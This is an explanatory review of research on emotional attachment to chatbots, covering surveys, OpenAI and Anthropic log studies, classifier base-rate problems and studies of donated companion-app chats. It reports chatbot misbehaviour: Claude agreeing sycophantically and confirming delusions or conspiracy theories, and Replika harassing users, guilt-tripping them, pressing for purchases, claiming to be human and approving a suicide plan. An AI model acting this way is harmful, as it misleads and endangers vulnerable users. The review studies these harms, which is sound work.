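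Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. But they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people again went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

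The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger, because that effect appeared with both measures, while the reverse effect appeared with only one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that this is because the broader measure reflects a fairly stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use wouldn't be expected to change. That's plausible, but a single question is also more easily swayed by a passing mood, and the effect could be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

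Even a clear sequence wouldn't prove cause, because something else could have changed between surveys and affected both loneliness and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving, breaking up and becoming a parent, and found that major events did not predict an increase in chatbot use. A gradual change such as worsening depression is harder to rule out. A person whose loneliness was already growing might start talking to a chatbot halfway through the study, and the chatbot would then appear to have caused the later loneliness.

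Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. They identified neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of people's social networks and problematic use as factors in loneliness. Folk and Dunn's sample, by contrast, included many people who never used chatbots socially. Among regular users, differences in loneliness may have more to do with people's circumstances and how they use the chatbot than with hours spent.

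The effects of chatbots matter most for severely lonely people, who may also be the least well studied. Dunn says it remains unknown whether chatbots help or harm them. An average across 2,000 adults could hide a benefit or a serious harm to someone with nobody to talk to.

### The benefits that users report

De Freitas cites a survey in which 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. If even some of them are right, this matters more than a difference of half a point in average well-being. But nobody can know what they would have done without the app, and a survey can't include anyone who died, so it can't show whether companion chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

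Smaller benefits are more common. In Common Sense Media's survey, 18 per cent of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions, and 31 per cent found conversations with them at least as satisfying as conversations with friends. Replika users in other studies report feeling less lonely. Experiments support these reports, having found that people feel less lonely straight after a conversation.

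Dunn accepts the short-term benefit but doubts that it lasts. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you're starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. Her view is consistent with what users report, because a person can feel better after each conversation and still become lonelier over several months.

In Gallup's survey, young people who coped with loneliness by scrolling through short videos and posts found it about as helpful as others found spending time with friends in person. Yet young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. This is a reason to be careful with such ratings, because someone can accurately report that an activity eased a bad evening without knowing how it affects their loneliness over a year.

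### Attachment, addiction or neither

De Freitas thinks that users of companion apps meet all four markers of attachment, but a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, covering 12 studies, concludes that the evidence falls short of true attachment or addiction. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers have measured, and several of the questionnaires in use could not establish either attachment or addiction.

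The Chatbot Intensity Scale, which Zhang and colleagues used in both studies, has seven items. They include daily time, whether chatting is part of the user's routine, pride in using chatbots, and how many chatbots the user feels at ease talking to about private matters. This last item scores someone who confides in nine chatbots higher than someone devoted to one, which is almost the opposite of attachment. Only two items concern separation. In the first round of the follow-up study, participants averaged only 3.54 out of 7 for feeling out of touch after a while without chatbots. They averaged 4.97 for being sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, but many people would feel the same about losing a favourite television series.

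The scale is no better at detecting addiction, because it has no questions about trying and failing to cut down, or about continuing to use chatbots despite damage to work, sleep or relationships. A high score shows that chatbots are a big part of someone's day and that the person likes this.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring attachment. Their main measure was how sad participants felt when the conversations ended, which they asked about each week. They also measured feeling understood, willingness to disclose, and reliance. Reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, but also using information it had provided, which people do with a search engine. Sadness at the end of a conversation is also milder than grief, although in their trial it was greater among people given a warmer chatbot.

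Another questionnaire, the Machine Companionship Scale, measures how meaningful users find the connection and how in step with the machine they feel. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, adapted it for people meeting a chatbot for the first time. The definition of machine companionship they use requires that the user experience the connection as positive. A user who hates the app but can't stop opening it could therefore score low, so the scale is of little use for finding dependence.

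Comparisons with other relationships give De Freitas's side better support. In one of his surveys, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. This suggests attachment is more likely with a companion app than with an assistant, although people who already wanted a close bond may have been more likely to choose Replika. The comparison also measures only closeness. De Freitas's evidence for the four markers comes from different studies, mostly of different people, so it does not show that the same users display all four.

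"Attachment" therefore seems a reasonable description of some users, and the review's caution seems right for chatbot users in general. The case for "addiction" is weaker. About a quarter of the people who returned for the follow-up study had stopped using chatbots within roughly a year, which would be surprising if addiction were widespread among them. The heaviest users at the start were the least likely to stop, so a smaller group could still find it hard to quit.

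## What AI companies find in their own chat logs

Companies that run chatbots have records of what users typed, so they don't have to rely on what people remember and are willing to say in surveys. OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it began working with the MIT Media Lab in autumn 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published several estimates, which put emotional conversations at a few per cent of use and signs of strong attachment or serious harm well below 1 per cent. With hundreds of millions of users, such small percentages can still mean many people, but they are hard to measure accurately.

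### How a company counts chats that nobody reads

Staff can't read millions of private conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. So the companies run classifiers on the conversations, and researchers see only the labels or the totals.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used 25 of these classifiers. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 check for specific signs, such as ChatGPT calling the user "honey" or the user saying that ChatGPT is easier to talk to than friends. A specific classifier runs only if a related broad one has flagged the conversation. This saves a lot of computing, but it can miss an affectionate remark in an otherwise practical conversation.

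OpenAI stored the labels under an internal user number, so the researchers could follow the same person for weeks without seeing what they wrote. Anthropic's tool, Clio, labels conversations too, but it also has a model describe each one without identifying details, then groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. Researchers can learn from the summaries what a type of conversation is like, although the summaries are sometimes inaccurate.

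People still have to read a few conversations to check Claude's labels. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that three people labelled a total of 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, for instance by sending feedback. They agreed with Claude on the type of emotional conversation 84.3 per cent of the time. People who send feedback may have different conversations from people who don't, so the accuracy could be higher or lower for other conversations.

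### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million conversations, concentrating on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day, with a random sample of voice users, so neither group represents people who only type.

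The classifiers flagged heavy users' conversations more often on every measure, and more than twice as often on some, including the use of pet names. But most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English showed few signs of emotion, triggering most classifiers in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. They might talk to ChatGPT for hours a day for other reasons, such as practising a language. Only the top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

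Phang and colleagues also invited both groups to answer a short survey and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The groups' answers differed surprisingly little. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group felt this way. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, so it missed anyone who never used the site. That could include some users of voice mode, which was at first available only on phones.

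Among about 400 heavy users who answered the survey and spoke mostly English, those who called ChatGPT a friend were more likely to have conversations that the classifiers flagged as showing affection or seeking support. This is good evidence that the classifiers detect something real, because the survey answers were collected separately from the labels. The link holds only on average, so one flagged conversation doesn't show that a particular person is attached.

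The researchers looked at heavy users with at least 14 days of use to see whether they became more emotional over time. The share of flagged conversations stayed level or fell for most of them and rose for a small group. Some of the falls may have occurred because the study began following people on an unusually busy day, and some of the rises may have followed a bereavement or break-up that the researchers had no way of knowing about.

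Company logs are also poor evidence of what causes emotional use. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones. But when researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in an accompanying trial, they found no clear evidence that speech makes people more emotional, so the difference in the logs probably arises because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

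### Support and guidance on Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers nearly 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025. Anthropic classed 2.9 per cent of them as "affective", meaning that the user came for emotional or psychological reasons. Most of these users wanted coaching or advice about relationships. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations. Romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1 per cent, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage it.

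These percentages depend on what Anthropic chose to exclude. It left out writing tasks, such as non-interactive stories, and roleplay with fewer than four user messages. It also left out requests for medical information, although someone who asks what a scan result means may also want comfort. In a separate check, 14 per cent of the conversations that Claude judged emotionally significant fell outside all of Anthropic's categories.

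The number of conversations is also a poor measure of how much time people spend on companionship, since a companionship chat with 200 messages counts the same as a brief question about cooking. Anthropic noticed that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship. People in interviews similarly describe bonds that began with a practical request.

A newer study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), sampled one conversation from each of about 639,000 users in March and April 2026. In roughly 6 per cent of the conversations, users asked what to do in their personal lives. This category includes questions about careers, health and money, so the figure doesn't show that emotional use had doubled in a year. Only 12 per cent of the guidance conversations were mainly about relationships, or about 0.7 per cent of the whole sample.

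The same study found that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. For example, it might agree that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The rate was 18 per cent when users disagreed with Claude and 9 per cent when they didn't. Someone who keeps arguing with Claude about a quarrel is therefore more likely to be told what they want to hear, possibly when they most need another view.

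Anthropic used these patterns to train later models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. It can't say how much of the improvement came from this training, because other things changed between the two models.

### OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI was looking for worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of other relationships, well-being or obligations. These patterns are closer to emotional overreliance than to attachment in general, so the estimate might exclude someone who loves ChatGPT but also has a full social life.

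ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.15 per cent of that is about 1.2 million people. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same rate would give about 1.35 million, but OpenAI did not publish a new rate. Both estimates are for a single week. The total over a year might be only slightly larger if the flagged users are mostly the same people every week, but it could be many times larger if they keep changing.

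In the October post, OpenAI also estimates that an update to its model cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80 per cent. This estimate covers only what ChatGPT writes, and its users may be as attached as before. The same limitation applies to a more recent forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), that replies breaking the company's mental-health rules will fall from 0.03 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 0.02 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. To make the forecast, OpenAI took real conversations with the older model and had the new one rewrite the last reply, so no user ever responded to the new replies.

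The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent as evidence that some users have developed, or risk developing, "pathological emotional dependence", which it says involves craving, submission and self-deception. The estimate is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a model found possible signs of attachment in people's messages and nobody assessed the people themselves.

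### Why rare chats are hard to count

Even an accurate classifier can give misleading results when it searches for something rare. Suppose a company has 1 million chats, and 1,000 of them (0.1 per cent) are of the type it wants to count. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 900 chats correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

| | Truly of this type | Not of this type | Total |
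|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged chats are real cases, or about 8 per cent. If the company reported the share of chats flagged, the figure would be 1.09 per cent, nearly 11 times the true one. The classifier rarely flags an ordinary chat by mistake, but there are so many ordinary chats that the mistakes outnumber the real cases.

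A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. It subtracts the rate of false alarms from the flagged share, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

(1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%

But a small mistake about the error rates makes the answer badly wrong. If the company believed that its classifier wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of ordinary chats instead of 1 per cent, the same formula would give about 0.21 per cent, roughly twice the true rate. If it believed the rate was 1.1 per cent, the answer would be below zero.

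Using two classifiers in a row helps. If the second has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 810 real chats and 100 false ones pass both, so 89 per cent of the final group is real. But two language models reading the same text are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If the first misclassifies a piece of fiction, the second may well do so too.

The classifiers behind the published figures must raise far fewer false alarms than the one in this example, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everything couldn't produce a total of 0.03 per cent. They could still be wrong about most of what they flag. If OpenAI's 0.03 per cent is the share of messages flagged, before any correction for errors, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.02 per cent of ordinary messages, two-thirds of the flagged messages are mistakes. To measure an error rate that low, one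 in 5,000, people would have to check many thousands of ordinary messages. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

Longer conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake if a classifier checks each message separately and one flag is enough to count the whole conversation. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per message, the chance of wrongly flagging a conversation is about 10 per cent for 10 messages and 63 per cent for 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they could look more emotional for this reason alone. When Phang and colleagues adjusted for length in their trial data, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern remained. For the platform data, the model classified each conversation as a whole, which should have reduced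 the problem.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether conversations with Claude went badly, which counts of emotional conversations don't show. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

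Suppose a man asks Claude about an argument with his girlfriend. If Claude tells him she is clearly a narcissist, it may distort his view of reality. If he asks whether he was wrong and simply accepts Claude's answer, Claude's values may replace his own. If he then sends her a break-up message that Claude wrote, he may have done something he wouldn't have chosen himself.

The researchers can't usually tell whether any of this harmed him, because they rarely learn from a transcript what a person deeply values or what they did next. They therefore mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation created an opportunity for distortion. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who has power over patients through controlling access to medicines and shaping how they understand their illness. A good doctor uses that power as patients would wish. Likewise, the man might reread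 the message a year later and still agree with all of it.

Disempowerment is "actualized" when the transcript contains signs that it happened. Some users told Claude they had sent a message it drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others adopted a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of these users still believed the theory, so looking only for regret would have missed them.

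A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest for potential distortion and user vulnerability, from none to severe. Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

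These averages are low partly because so many people use Claude for work. Software development made up around 40 per cent of conversations, and under 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot used mainly to discuss people's private lives could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

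Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. They found no signs of actual distortion of value judgements, but someone who has gradually adopted a chatbot's values may not notice the change, let alone mention it. The researchers think their figures are probably too low, because few people return to the same conversation to report that the advice went wrong.

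False alarms, unlike missed cases, could make the figures too high. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But there are only four levels, so a rating can be within one level and still confuse "moderate" with "severe". The result therefore doesn't show how many of the severe ratings were correct. The model also can't check whether what users say is true. Someone who says that a former partner is stalking them may be right, in which case Claude's agreement isn't a distortion. The researchers say that the method can't provide precise rates.

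If Claude's rates applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would involve severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 would involve severe vulnerability. One person in a long crisis could account for many of these conversations. Any error in the rates would also be multiplied by 100 million.

The descriptions of these conversations may be more useful than the rates. Claude was more likely to agree too readily with what a user already believed than to invent a falsehood, which it seldom did. It sometimes confirmed claims of surveillance or a divine mission in capital letters. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, so the distortion grew. People who wanted a moral verdict or a script also tended to ask for one directly and rarely objected to the answer. Confirming a delusion can deceive someone as thoroughly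 as a deliberate lie, but a search for pressure tactics or hidden goals would miss most of these conversations.

### Attachment and the risk of distortion

Sharma and colleagues treat attachment as an "amplifying factor", which isn't disempowering in itself but may make disempowerment more likely. The other three amplifying factors are vulnerability, dependence on the chatbot, and treating it as an authority. Their attachment scale runs from mild, which covers pleasant routines, to severe, where a user might say, "I don't know who I am without you".

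In conversations with moderate or severe attachment, people most often used Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. The great majority were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had created. Some kept "memory files" with a name, anniversaries and a shared history so that their partner would stay the same between conversations.

Conversations with stronger attachment tended to have potential for distortion more often. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, those with stronger attachment were also more likely to show actual distortion. Attachment and treating Claude as an authority had the strongest links of the four factors. The researchers suggest that an attached user might put pleasing the chatbot ahead of their own interests.

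But the same model rated attachment and distortion from the same transcript, so an intense conversation might score highly on both. Long conversations also give each more opportunities to appear. The results fit the idea that attachment makes people easier to mislead, but they would look much the same if distress led people both to become attached to Claude and to send regrettable messages.

### The rise during 2025

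Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied changes over time in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual distortion also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

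The increase came around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models might have been more likely to agree with users or make decisions for them. But the rates climbed over several months, and a change caused only by new models should have appeared as soon as people started using them.

People also brought more personal subjects to Claude during this time, but that explains only part of the rise, because the rates increased within the high-risk subjects too. Signs of vulnerability became much more common, perhaps because users had grown more comfortable sharing their problems. Sharma and colleagues think this is more likely than people in general becoming so much more vulnerable in a year.

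The rise could also come from how people use the feedback buttons. If Claude makes fewer coding mistakes, fewer programmers will complain, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated sample even if their number hasn't changed. Users also rated conversations with potential for distortion more favourably than average, so the sample may have overrepresented them from the start. The researchers can't separate these explanations and suspect that several are true at once. The figures therefore don't show whether Claude became more or less harmful over the year.

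### What the companies' figures leave out

Companies decide what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic's June 2025 study deliberately left out delusions and extreme patterns of use, which are among the most worrying possibilities. Anthropic researchers examined delusions only in the later work with Sharma. OpenAI and Anthropic also define their categories differently and count different things, so their figures don't show whose users are more attached.

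Outsiders can't rerun the analyses because the chats are private, but they can reuse the methods, since Phang's and Sharma's teams both published the instructions they gave their classifiers. The companies have released some unflattering results, including the 25 per cent rate of sycophancy and the rise during 2025, but readers can't know what else they measured.

Another weakness is that Anthropic's studies of emotional use and distortion both examined conversations one at a time. Someone who tells Claude about their day every evening for a year might produce 365 conversations that each look harmless. Anthropic found an average of no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any emotional category, so a few heavy users didn't dominate the emotional-use sample. But a random sample from 13 days would include only some of a devoted user's chats, and Anthropic acknowledges that such users may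 exist. OpenAI linked each user's labels, so it could follow heavy users over time, but it knew very little about their lives outside ChatGPT.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found emotional engagement in at least 30.5 per cent of complaints on that Reddit forum in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, although it made up only 1.8 per cent of ChatGPT usage in OpenAI's data. People who complain on Reddit aren't typical users, but the contrast suggests that the few who engage with ChatGPT emotionally may care about it far more than other users do.

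None of these figures comes from a companion app, and Anthropic warns that services built for companionship may show very different patterns. De Freitas's comparison of Replika and ChatGPT users suggests the same. The companies that make companion apps publish little about their logs, so most of what researchers know about conversations on them comes from chats that users chose to share.

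## What donated and publicly shared chats show

Chats that users of companion apps donate or post online contain a lot of confiding and affection but few clear signs of overreliance. In some, the companion insults, pressures or sexually harasses the user, though these chats can't show how common that is.

WildChat, the largest public collection of real chatbot conversations, doesn't cover companion apps. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes it as 1,039,785 transcripts of people using ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. That study excluded conversations labelled as explicit from its analysis, which probably removed some romantic ones.

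People who donate their chats can hand over whole histories but may withhold embarrassing conversations, so donations may hide some extreme behaviour. People who post screenshots pick moments that are funny, touching or shocking. Routine exchanges, such as a companion asking how work went, seldom end up on Reddit, so posts probably exaggerate extreme behaviour.

### Signs of overreliance in donated chats

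Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 transcripts from 110 English-speaking adults who used Character.AI or Replika. They listed 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, based on 44 earlier papers, and 35 harms, based on another 69. Three to five people labelled each transcript independently, one message at a time, and a label counted only if most of them agreed on it.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2 per cent), but in only 9.8 per cent of the 12,726 user messages. Among those 72 transcripts, the median had four labelled messages. Five transcripts contained 60.7 per cent of all labelled messages, and the top two contained 43 per cent, so the 9.8 per cent figure depends heavily on a few people. In the 63.2 per cent figure, a person who made one affectionate remark counts the same as a person with 294 labelled messages.

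| Behaviour | Times labelled | Transcripts (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating the AI as a real companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Relying on it for comfort | 178 | 16 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or decisions | 87 | 13 |
| Calling it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less need for other people | 5 | 5 |
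| Struggling to stop using it | 1 | 1 |
| Six other behaviours | 158 | |

The two most common behaviours make up about 62 per cent of the 1,711 labels, and it is doubtful that either shows overreliance. Telling a chatbot that one's parents are fighting is an ordinary part of seeking support. The "real companion" label covers affection for the AI and talking to it as if it had experiences. One user got this label after asking a character for a story about its life as a spy, which could have been a game.

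Nguyen and colleagues accept that neither behaviour is harmful in itself. They treat all 14 as possible warning signs, which matter more when they recur together. That seems reasonable, but it means 63.2 per cent is the share of transcripts with a possible warning sign, so the share with overreliance must be lower.

The researchers define overreliance as compulsive, exclusive or judgement-weakening use. Four behaviours come closest to this: letting the AI judge, calling it irreplaceable, needing people less and struggling to stop. Between 13 and 24 transcripts (11 to 21 per cent) contain at least one of these behaviours, depending on how much they overlap. Even this range may be too high, because the label for letting the AI judge could apply to users who asked whether they were "overthinking" a worry about a relationship, as people often ask their friends.

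However, the transcripts could also miss overreliance, because most cover too little time to show a bond that took months to form. Among donors whose files had usable timestamps, half shared a history spanning about two and a half hours or less. A few very long histories raised the average to 92 days.

The researchers also tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviours automatically, which would let a company check a user's whole history for warning signs. At least one version of the classifier performed satisfactorily for 12 of them. But one in five test messages showed the behaviour in question. The behaviours are much rarer in real conversations, so false alarms would be a bigger problem there.

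### When a bad feeling counts as a harm

Nguyen and colleagues found harms in 12 transcripts, or 10.5 per cent. They counted a harm only if it came from the user's dealings with the chatbot or got worse because of them. They did not count depression that a user already had and only talked about.

In one clear case, a man told Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and it replied by asking his name. He was furious, said he felt ignored, and demanded that it pretend to be human for once. Another user felt guilty about not making enough time for her AI partner and worried that he no longer cared whether she came back. Replika users had described similar guilt on Reddit years earlier.

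Other cases are much less serious. One user chatted briefly with a character called Sarah, disliked her sense of humour and turned down her offer of friendship. Another user's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist. This reminded her that she couldn't afford one, and she wrote that she was starting to hate herself. The chatbot's message set off real distress, but a good friend might have given the same advice.

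The harm labels also include "dependency" and "attachment", which account for 24 of the 117 instances. This weakens the researchers' intended distinction between overreliance and harm. They report that relying on the AI for comfort most often occurred together with dependency, but the two labels describe nearly the same thing, so this is little evidence of whether reliance leads to harm. One of their examples of dependency is a user who thanked her chatbot because talking to it had made her feel much better. Someone else could easily count this as a benefit, but the researchers had no labels for benefits, so their results can't show whether these users were better or worse off overall.

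Letting the AI judge one's feelings or decisions coincided with a harm 20 times, or about one in every four times the label appeared. Treating the AI as a real companion coincided with a harm 27 times, or about one in 17. Giving up one's own judgement may therefore be a better warning sign than affection. But all of these harms come from 12 people, so one or two unusual users could have produced the difference.

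It is also hard to tell how consistently the researchers applied the rarer labels. They used "divorce" once, and report 33.3 per cent agreement on it and a score of 0.66 after correcting for chance. That correction should lower the figure, so they presumably calculated the two numbers from different sets of messages.

### How companions behave in posted excerpts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, focused on what the chatbot wrote. They collected 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika that 10,149 users had posted on the app's main Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers read 2,000 of them to work out categories of harmful behaviour, and the language model GPT-4o labelled the rest. The team identified 13 harmful behaviours in six categories.

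| Category | Share of harmful instances | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances; acting out an assault or a robbery |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Ignoring the user's feelings; control; manipulation; "cheating" |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | False facts; claiming not to feel like an AI |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure; slurs against minorities |
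| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging drug use; approving of suicidal plans |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it had watched the user |

These are shares of the harmful instances only. GPT-4o found harmful behaviour in 29.3 per cent of all the excerpts, while the two researchers found it in 454 of their 2,000, or 22.7 per cent. They picked those 2,000 at random and the gap is too large to be chance, so GPT-4o probably applied the labels more readily than they did. Neither percentage describes Replika's conversations in general, because users chose which ones to post.

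Manipulation made up only 3.5 per cent of the harmful instances, but the researchers used the term just for subtle influence, such as guilt or hints about purchases. In one chat, Replika asked for a necklace even though the user had too few coins to buy one. The researchers classed open pressure as "control", which made up a further 6.2 per cent. For example, Replika told someone to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me".

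If open pressure also counts as manipulation, the two labels cover about 1,000 of the 35,390 excerpts, or just under 3 per cent. Including false claims to be human, which can deceive users, could raise the total, but Zhang, Li and colleagues counted those as misinformation. The excerpts also can't show whether the company designed Replika to ask for necklaces or whether it learned to from its training text.

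Much of the harm looks more like incompetence than manipulation. The most common relational problem was disregard, at 13.2 per cent. When a user said that their daughter was being bullied, Replika remarked that it was Monday and time to get back to work. A chatbot can produce a callous-sounding reply like this simply by losing track of the conversation, but users were still hurt. The excerpts end in March 2023, so newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

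The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in the harm by who started it and how directly the chatbot was involved. They call Replika a perpetrator when it insults someone unprompted, and an instigator when it brings up drug use and makes it sound appealing. If the user starts the harmful behavior, Replika is a facilitator when it joins in and an enabler when it approves or fails to object. In one enabling case, a user revealed a plan to die the next day, and Replika advised doing it mindfully.

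To prevent unprovoked insults, a company can check the chatbot's messages alone. But the reply about mindfulness would be harmless in most conversations, so a safety system has to recognise what the user meant to catch it.

### Matching the user's mood

Companions might also encourage a bond by responding to users' emotions. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues extracted 39,554 conversations from screenshots posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about companion apps. They used a classifier to score each message for eight emotions, and kept the 17,822 conversations in which at least one user message scored highly for one of them. These conversations averaged only 6.4 messages, including both the user's and the chatbot's.

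The chatbots tended to reply with the same emotion the user had just expressed, for all eight emotions. Over a whole conversation, they expressed more joy, love and optimism than users did, less anger and disgust, and about as much sadness. When a user was sad, the reply tended to be more optimistic but less joyful.

Chu and colleagues suggest that this responsiveness helps users feel close to their companions, since people also bond when their emotions rise and fall together. But the main emotion in a user's message was fairly loosely linked to the main emotion in the reply. The link was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, rising to 0.23 when the user's message was strongly emotional.

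Some of the match may also come from the subject of the conversation. If a user writes about a haunted house, both sides will use frightening words even if nobody is afraid. The researchers showed that a chatbot's emotions followed its own user's more closely than those of a user in another conversation. But the other conversation would usually have had a different topic, so this comparison can't separate sharing a mood from sharing a topic. They also did not measure whether users felt closer afterwards.

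The researchers were more concerned about what they call emotional sycophancy, where a chatbot goes along with a user's feelings or fantasies even when these are destructive. In 26.8 per cent of the conversations, a moderation program flagged something the user had written as harassing, sexual, violent or related to self-harm. Chatbots played along with 60 to 70 per cent of the sexual and violent messages and refused or deflected fewer than 10 per cent. Polite refusals were more common for self-harm, at 12 per cent. The figures for chatbot replies are rough, because the model that sorted them matched human labels only 61.3 per cent of the time.

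### The role-play problem

When a chatbot is playing a pirate, the user wants it to play along with violence, even if that sounds alarming. The two dominant themes in Chu and colleagues' collection were characters from games and cartoons, and romantic or sexual scenes. The words that most distinguished the chatbots from their users included "smiles", "laughs" and "nods". The researchers take these as a sign of politeness, but these words are also typical stage directions in role-play.

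Zhang, Li and colleagues also counted role-play, which accounted for most of the physical aggression they found. One popular challenge on the forum was to give Replika an imaginary gun or knife and see what it did. A murder in such a test is poor evidence that Replika threatens ordinary users, but role-play can still harm people. Some users reported that Replika continued its sexual advances after they had clearly refused, and some of these users were minors.

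Nguyen and colleagues instead removed 41 of their original 155 transcripts because these consisted only of storytelling. Of the remaining transcripts, 63.2 per cent showed signs of overreliance. The share for the whole collection would be about 46 per cent if none of the 41 showed such signs, and 73 per cent if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the headline figure depends on excluding these transcripts.

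Other researchers analysed the same donations in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which counts 553 transcripts, presumably because it treats more of each user's conversations as separate. It excluded very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, leaving 145 transcripts. The filter kept 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI. The results therefore mostly concern people who talk to Character.AI as themselves, who may be a small minority of its users. In the Character.AI survey described earlier, 68.0 per cent of donated sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play.

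No filter can perfectly separate fiction from sincerity. Nguyen and colleagues' 12 harm cases include one user whose conversations centre on a fictional break-up with an "ex" called Jennifer and another who took part in an imagined flirtation. But people also express real feelings in invented scenes. One user's AI partner would make her a pretend cup of tea, and while they had it she asked why she kept feeling so bad. Discarding all role-play would have removed this exchange, which is one of the most sincere in the collection.

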